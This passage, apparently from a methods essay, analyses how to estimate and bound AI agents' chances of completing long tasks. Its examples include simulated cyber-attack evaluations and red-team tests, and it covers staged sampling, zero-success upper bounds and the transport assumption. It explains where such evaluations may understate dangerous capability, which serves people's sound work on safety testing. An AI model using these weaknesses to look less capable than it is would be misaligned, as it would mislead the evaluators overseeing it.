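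An agent may do worse from a clean, human-written state than from one it would reach itself, in which case the estimate could be too low. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume this does not happen, so that they can draw conclusions about deployment from records with no success at any milestone. Their *transport assumption* is that, after any history the agent could have in real use, its chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than the chance measured from the prepared state. They also require that no milestone can be skipped and that there is no other route. They point out that tests from prepared states do not check the transport assumption.

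The assumption can fail because an agent may continue its own work better than someone else's, especially if it would otherwise have to relearn how the project is organised, as Graviet and Shah's restarted agents did. An evaluator could test the assumption by comparing success rates from both kinds of state at the early milestones, where arrival states are easy to collect, but the later milestones would remain unchecked.

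The direction of the error may also differ between models. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a task that required them to find a generated value, complete a series of other actions and then use the value. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the value in 65.5% of runs with an uninformative extra message and in 95.4% with a message explaining how to connect to the different services. The explanatory message made Gemini 3.7 Flash less likely to find the value. A prepared state contains much more information than one message, so comparing two models from identical prepared states may favour one of them.

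### How later evaluations multiply stages

*FORTIS* (2026) tests whether an agent selects the right skill for a request and, separately, whether it stays within a skill's limits when given the correct one. The second test therefore starts from a prepared state, and it uses different requests from the first. The product of the two success rates is below 15% for every model. *FORTIS* presents this as an optimistic upper bound that assumes independence, but a product of averages is not an upper bound in general. If a model succeeds on 40% of requests in the first test and 35% in the second, the product is 14%. The true rate of success at both steps could be 35% if the model selects the right skill for every request on which it would stay within the skill's limits.

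Testing stages separately is easier to justify in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), where the task is a disk-moving puzzle. The researchers estimated the success rate per step by running their system on a random subset of the steps. The disk positions can contain everything that matters for the next move, and when they do, a state prepared for a test is the same as one the system reaches on its own. Few agent tasks have this property.

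Shao and colleagues use checkpoints without restarting any runs. They report how many runs reach the checkpoint of finding the value, and how many of those finish the task. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, most runs that found the value finished. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, finding it no longer reliably predicted success, and many more failures came after that point. Milestones that divide the difficulty well for one model may therefore be poorly placed for its successor.

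### An average of 22 steps out of 32

Many evaluations report the average number of steps an agent completes instead of multiplying the success probabilities of successive stages. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulated computer network, called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts and finished the whole attack in three of them. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, averaging 16 steps, and no model before Mythos Preview had completed the attack.

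The ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total. Three attempts completed all 32 steps, which accounts for 96 of the total, and the other seven averaged about 18. The average would have been the same if every attempt had stopped at step 22, or if six had finished and the other four had completed seven steps each.

To estimate a completion probability from the average number of steps completed, an evaluator has to assume where attempts fail. If every step had the same chance of success and an attempt ended at its first failure, an average of 16 steps would imply a 95.3% chance of success per step and a 22% chance of finishing. If Opus 4.6 nearly always got stuck at step 17, the average would also be 16, but the chance of finishing could be one in a million. None of its attempts finished, but under the first assumption, ten attempts would all fail 9% of the time.

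Recording every step of the ten Mythos Preview attempts wouldn't make the estimate more precise either. If seven of the ten attempts passed some step and three of those seven finished, multiplying the two fractions would give 7/10 × 3/7 = 3/10, the same as the direct estimate. The intermediate counts always cancel when all the fractions come from the same complete attempts. Milestones improve precision only if the evaluator runs extra trials starting from them.

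In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported six successes in ten attempts for a newer version of Mythos Preview and three in ten for GPT-5.5. The Decoder had reported two in ten for GPT-5.5 from an earlier AISI evaluation. With ten attempts each, the 95% Wilson intervals are about 11–60% for three successes and 31–83% for six, so these counts alone do not establish that the newer Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5. A hundred full attempts per model would reduce the standard error to about five percentage points, and at these success rates an evaluator does not need milestones.

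## What can be said when no run succeeds

On some tasks, an agent fails every complete attempt and every trial that the evaluator restarts partway through. The estimate is then zero, although the true completion probability is probably not. The failures still limit how large that probability can be, and failures late in the task limit it much more than failures at the start.

### What each method returns

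Suppose an evaluator applies forward flux sampling to the rewriting task, with interfaces at 50, 100 and 150 passing tests. One attempt in five reaches 50 tests, one trial in ten from there reaches 100, and one in twenty from there reaches 150. None of the 300 trials started from 150 passes all 200 tests. The estimate is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0 = 0, and the error formula fails because it divides by the last factor. If no trial had got from 50 tests to 100, the evaluator would have had no states to restart from at the later interfaces and would have learned nothing about those stages.

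The evaluator should keep such zeros when averaging several calculations, as Allen and colleagues advise for the trees of branched growth. If eight of ten calculations give zero and two give 0.00005, the estimate is 0.00001. Leaving out the zeros would make it five times as high.

Adaptive multilevel splitting, which replaces the least advanced runs with branches from those further ahead, can stop even earlier. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) uses the term *extinction* for the case in which all the remaining runs have the same maximum value of the order parameter, so the algorithm has no run further ahead to copy. The estimate is then zero, because its last factor is the share of runs that reached B. Such ties are rare in a molecular simulation with short time steps, but they are more likely with an agent's test count, which takes only whole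 numbers. If the remaining 50 runs all peak at 150 tests, for example, the calculation stops.

When no run succeeds, weighted ensemble gives an estimate of zero because no weight has reached B. A tiny positive estimate may be little more informative. *Statistical uncertainty analysis for small-sample, high log-variance data* (2018) lists folding rates for two proteins from independent weighted ensemble simulations. The 15 results for one protein spread over 20 orders of magnitude, and the 13 for the other over 69. For both proteins, the mean and its standard error were about as large as the largest single result. If every repeat gives zero, an evaluator who estimates the error from the spread between repeats would get an error of zero.

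Transition path sampling gives no estimate, because it needs a successful run to start from. Transition interface sampling can still sample runs that reach the earlier interfaces, but its estimate of the last factor is zero if no run reaches B.

### An upper bound from failures

If the completion probability is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

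p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Ruling out a success probability of 1% or more at 95% confidence takes 299 runs, all of them failures. Kaur (2026) gives this figure for tests of harmful model outputs in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Ruling out a probability of 0.001% or more takes about 300,000 runs, again with no successes.

The staged calculation gets there with far fewer. The first three factors multiply to 0.001, so one attempt in a thousand reaches 150 tests. The 300 failures from there put a 95% bound of about 0.01 on the last factor. The completion probability is therefore at most about

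0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

If the evaluator used 200, 400 and 800 trials for the first three stages and 300 after that, the total is 1,700 trials, none longer than a complete attempt. If a complete attempt takes eight hours, the trials take at most about a year and a half on one machine, compared with 274 years for 300,000 complete attempts.

The advantage depends on how far the agent gets. If 300 attempts all fail to reach 50 tests, the bound is 1%, the same as with direct simulation. An extra interface late in the task can tighten the bound. If 5% of trials from 150 tests reached 180, and 300 trials from 180 all failed, the bound would fall to 0.0000005.

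Kaur's formulas also show why the late failures are much stronger evidence. They give the factor by which a record without successes changes the odds between two possible rates, one twice the other. Suppose the completion probability is either 0.00001 or half that, and the two cases differ only in the last stage. After 300 failed complete attempts, the odds on the higher value fall by about 0.15%. After 300 failed trials from the third interface, they fall by a factor of 4.5. For ordinary tests with at most 100,000 independent trials, Kaur calculates that a record without successes cannot halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 0.000014.

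Even with no observed transitions, a Bayesian estimate of the rate can be above zero, but its value comes almost entirely from the prior. *On the importance of statistics in molecular simulations* uses a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, which gives a mean estimate of (n + 1)/Θ after n transitions in a total simulated time Θ. If a protein folds once per second on average and ten runs of 10 microseconds show no folding, this estimate is 10,000 per second, which is 10,000 times too high. Another common prior gives n/Θ, which is zero in this case.

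### What the staged bound assumes

The bound of 0.00001 does not include the error in the first three factors. With the trial numbers above, each is estimated from about 40 successes, and by the error formula their product has a relative error of about 26%. To allow for this, the evaluator can accept a 2.5% chance of error for the product and another 2.5% for the last factor. The upper limits are then about 0.0017 for the product and 0.012 for the last factor, and the bound doubles to 0.00002.

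The second assumption is harder to check. The 300 trials started from about 40 stored states, which must include the kinds that lead to success. Suppose 5% of arrivals at 150 tests have a design that always leads to success, and the rest never succeed. The true completion probability is then 0.00005, five times the bound. There is still a 13% chance that none of the 40 stored states has this design, in which case all 300 trials fail.

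An evaluator can get a more conservative bound by counting states instead of trials, because in the worst case each state either always succeeds or always fails, and repeated trials from it add nothing. If no trial from 40 independent states succeeds, the upper bound is 7.2% on the last factor and 0.00007 on the completion probability, before allowing for errors in the earlier factors. The bound is even weaker if the 40 states descend from a few early attempts. One trial from each of 300 independent arrival states would restore the original bound, but collecting those states would take about 6,000 trials at the third stage, started from many more independent arrivals at the second interface.

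A report of zero successes should also state the number of attempts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines selected claims from AI developers. The OpenAI result covers repeated attempts at one task, Anthropic's counts tasks with 30 attempts each, and Google's Gemini report counts a task as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeds. If an agent solves none of ten tasks in 30 attempts each, it has failed 300 times in total but only 30 times on any one task, so the upper bound on its success rate for each task is about 10%. The paper also notes that a reported 0% without a denominator or a rounding rule may not mean exactly zero successes.

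### Forty failures at four milestones

If an agent never passes the first milestone, the evaluator has no arrival states and can test the later milestones only from prepared ones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a record in which the agent fails every such test a *clean sheet*. They calculate how many times an agent could try the task after deployment before its chance of completing it exceeds a chosen limit. That number depends mainly on what a failure erases.

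In this model, the agent has to pass k milestones in a fixed order. Each attempt is one try at the next milestone, not a complete run. A success moves the agent forward, and a failure sends it back to its last checkpoint. Under *full reset* there are no checkpoints, so every failure sends the agent back to the start. Under *full retention* the agent keeps every milestone it has passed. An agent that gets a fresh computer after each failure resembles the full reset case, and one that can keep working on the same files is closer to full retention.

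If each milestone has the same small success probability p, the chance of finishing within B attempts is approximately

- full reset: B × pᵏ
- full retention: (Bp)ᵏ/k!

If a task has four milestones and an agent has a 0.001 chance of passing each one per attempt, its chance of completing the task within 100 attempts is about one in ten billion if each failure erases all progress, and about four in a million if all progress is kept.

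A bound for any budget comes from counting the ways to finish. Under full reset, the agent needs an unbroken series of k successes, which can end at any of B − k + 1 attempts. The probability of finishing is therefore at most

(B − k + 1) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

With four milestones and 100 attempts, four consecutive successes can occur in 97 positions. With a checkpoint after the second milestone, the agent needs two separate pairs of consecutive successes, which can be placed in 4,753 ways. Under full retention, the four successes can fall anywhere, in about 3.9 million ways. The probability of each way is at most the product of the four milestone probabilities.

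Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied the model to data from the DeepMind study by Phuong and colleagues that introduced the milestone method. Without guidance, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra had both failed all ten runs at each of the four milestones in a task called "Implement paper". Phuong and colleagues had reported a Bayesian 97.5% upper bound below one in 2,700 on the probability of success in a single complete run, but made no claim about repeated attempts.

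The reanalysis keeps every set of milestone probabilities under which 40 failures in a row would have at least a 2.5% chance. If all four probabilities are equal, each can be at most 8.81%, because 0.9119⁴⁰ = 0.025, and their product is at most about 0.00006. Under full reset, the bound stays below 1% as long as (B − 3) × 0.00006 does, which allows 169 attempts. A computer search over all permitted combinations of probabilities raised this limit to 185, because an agent that passes one milestone and then fails has used two attempts before it can start again.

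Under full retention, where an agent keeps its files after a failure, the same record allows only ten attempts if the chance of passing all four milestones is to stay below 1%. With an 8.81% chance at each milestone, the chance of passing all four is about 0.8% in ten attempts and exceeds 1% in eleven. An evaluator who doesn't know whether an agent will keep its files can safely use only the limit of ten.

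The following results, also for a limit of 1% and 97.5% confidence, show how the number of permitted attempts changes with the size of the record:

| Milestones | Failures at each | Attempts permitted, full reset | Attempts permitted, full retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

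The full reset figures use the simple formula, which gives 169 instead of 185 for the four-milestone record. Doubling the number of failures roughly halves the highest plausible success rate at each milestone. With four milestones, this multiplies the corresponding number of attempts by about 11 to 15 under full reset, but at most doubles it under full retention.

The gap becomes very large for agents that can make many attempts. To show that an agent has at most a 0.0001 probability of completing a four-milestone task within a million attempts, an evaluator needs about 1,200 failures under full reset and 16 million under full retention.

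Checkpoints also affect where to test. Suppose p is 0.01 at each of four milestones, the agent can make 10,000 attempts, and a checkpoint follows the third milestone. Passing the first three in a row takes about a million attempts on average, but the fourth takes only about 100, so the agent will almost certainly pass it if it gets that far with enough attempts left. Nearly all the tests should therefore be divided equally among the first three milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, when the completion probability is very small, any other division needs more failures for the same certificate.

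### When the milestones share a cause

These results depend on the untested transport assumption that success rates from prepared states cap the agent's chances in deployment. Because the milestone probabilities multiply, even a modest violation can raise the bound substantially. If the agent's chance at each milestone were twice the cap, the bound for 169 attempts under full reset would rise from 1% to about 16%.

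The cap must also hold after every possible history, not just on average. It fails under the hidden condition described earlier, which holds with probability r and decides a whole series of attempts, because an agent that has passed one milestone will certainly pass the next.

If such a condition governed the four-milestone record and the 40 tests were independent, the failures would rule out only values of r above 8.8%. The probability of completing the task could then be as high as 8.8%, nearly 1,500 times the product of 0.00006. Forty failures of the complete task would give the same bound, so splitting the task into milestones would not have lowered it.

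The bounds also apply only to a task whose milestones are truly unavoidable.

### Starting from an assisted success

If every ordinary run fails, an evaluator can still start transition path sampling from a successful run in which the agent had a hint about the program's design. That run already shows that the tests can be passed within the step budget.

The hinted run also helps locate the difficulty. The evaluator deletes the hint from the saved context and restarts the agent from snapshots along the run. Suppose none of 20 continuations succeeds from any snapshot before the agent chose the design, but 6 of 20 succeed from the snapshot just after. The agent can then carry out the design reasonably often, and its main difficulty is choosing it. If continuations from the later snapshots also fail, the hint helped with only one of several obstacles.

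An assisted run can also expose a gap in the staged bound. If it uses a design that none of the 40 stored states had, the 300 failures are no evidence about that route. But one assisted run shows only one route, and the chain will rarely leave it. A hint that contains something the agent could not have found, such as a password, is worse, because the chain would then consist of runs that an unaided agent could never produce.

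The chain gives no completion probability, because it contains only successes. Even if every restart failed, the program would count the successful assisted run again each time.

Two agents with very different chances of success could produce the same chain. For example, one might choose the right design in 1% of its attempts and the other in one attempt in a billion, while both work equally well afterwards. If both chains started from the same assisted run, nearly all successful restarts would begin after the choice, where the agents behave alike. The expert fallback in the milestone method lowers the estimate for each piece of help, but by a fixed formula that doesn't depend on how likely the agent was to take that step unaided.

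To get a probability, the evaluator has to measure how often the unaided agent makes the decision that the hint supplied. This can take little computation if the decision comes early. Suppose the agent chooses its design in its first message. Generating 100,000 first messages without a hint takes as many steps as 100 complete attempts of 1,000 steps. If ten of them contain the right design and 5% of the unaided continuations from those ten states succeed, this route contributes 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.000005 to the completion probability. Other routes can only add to that. This method is forward flux sampling with its first interface at the decision, which the evaluator located using the assisted run.
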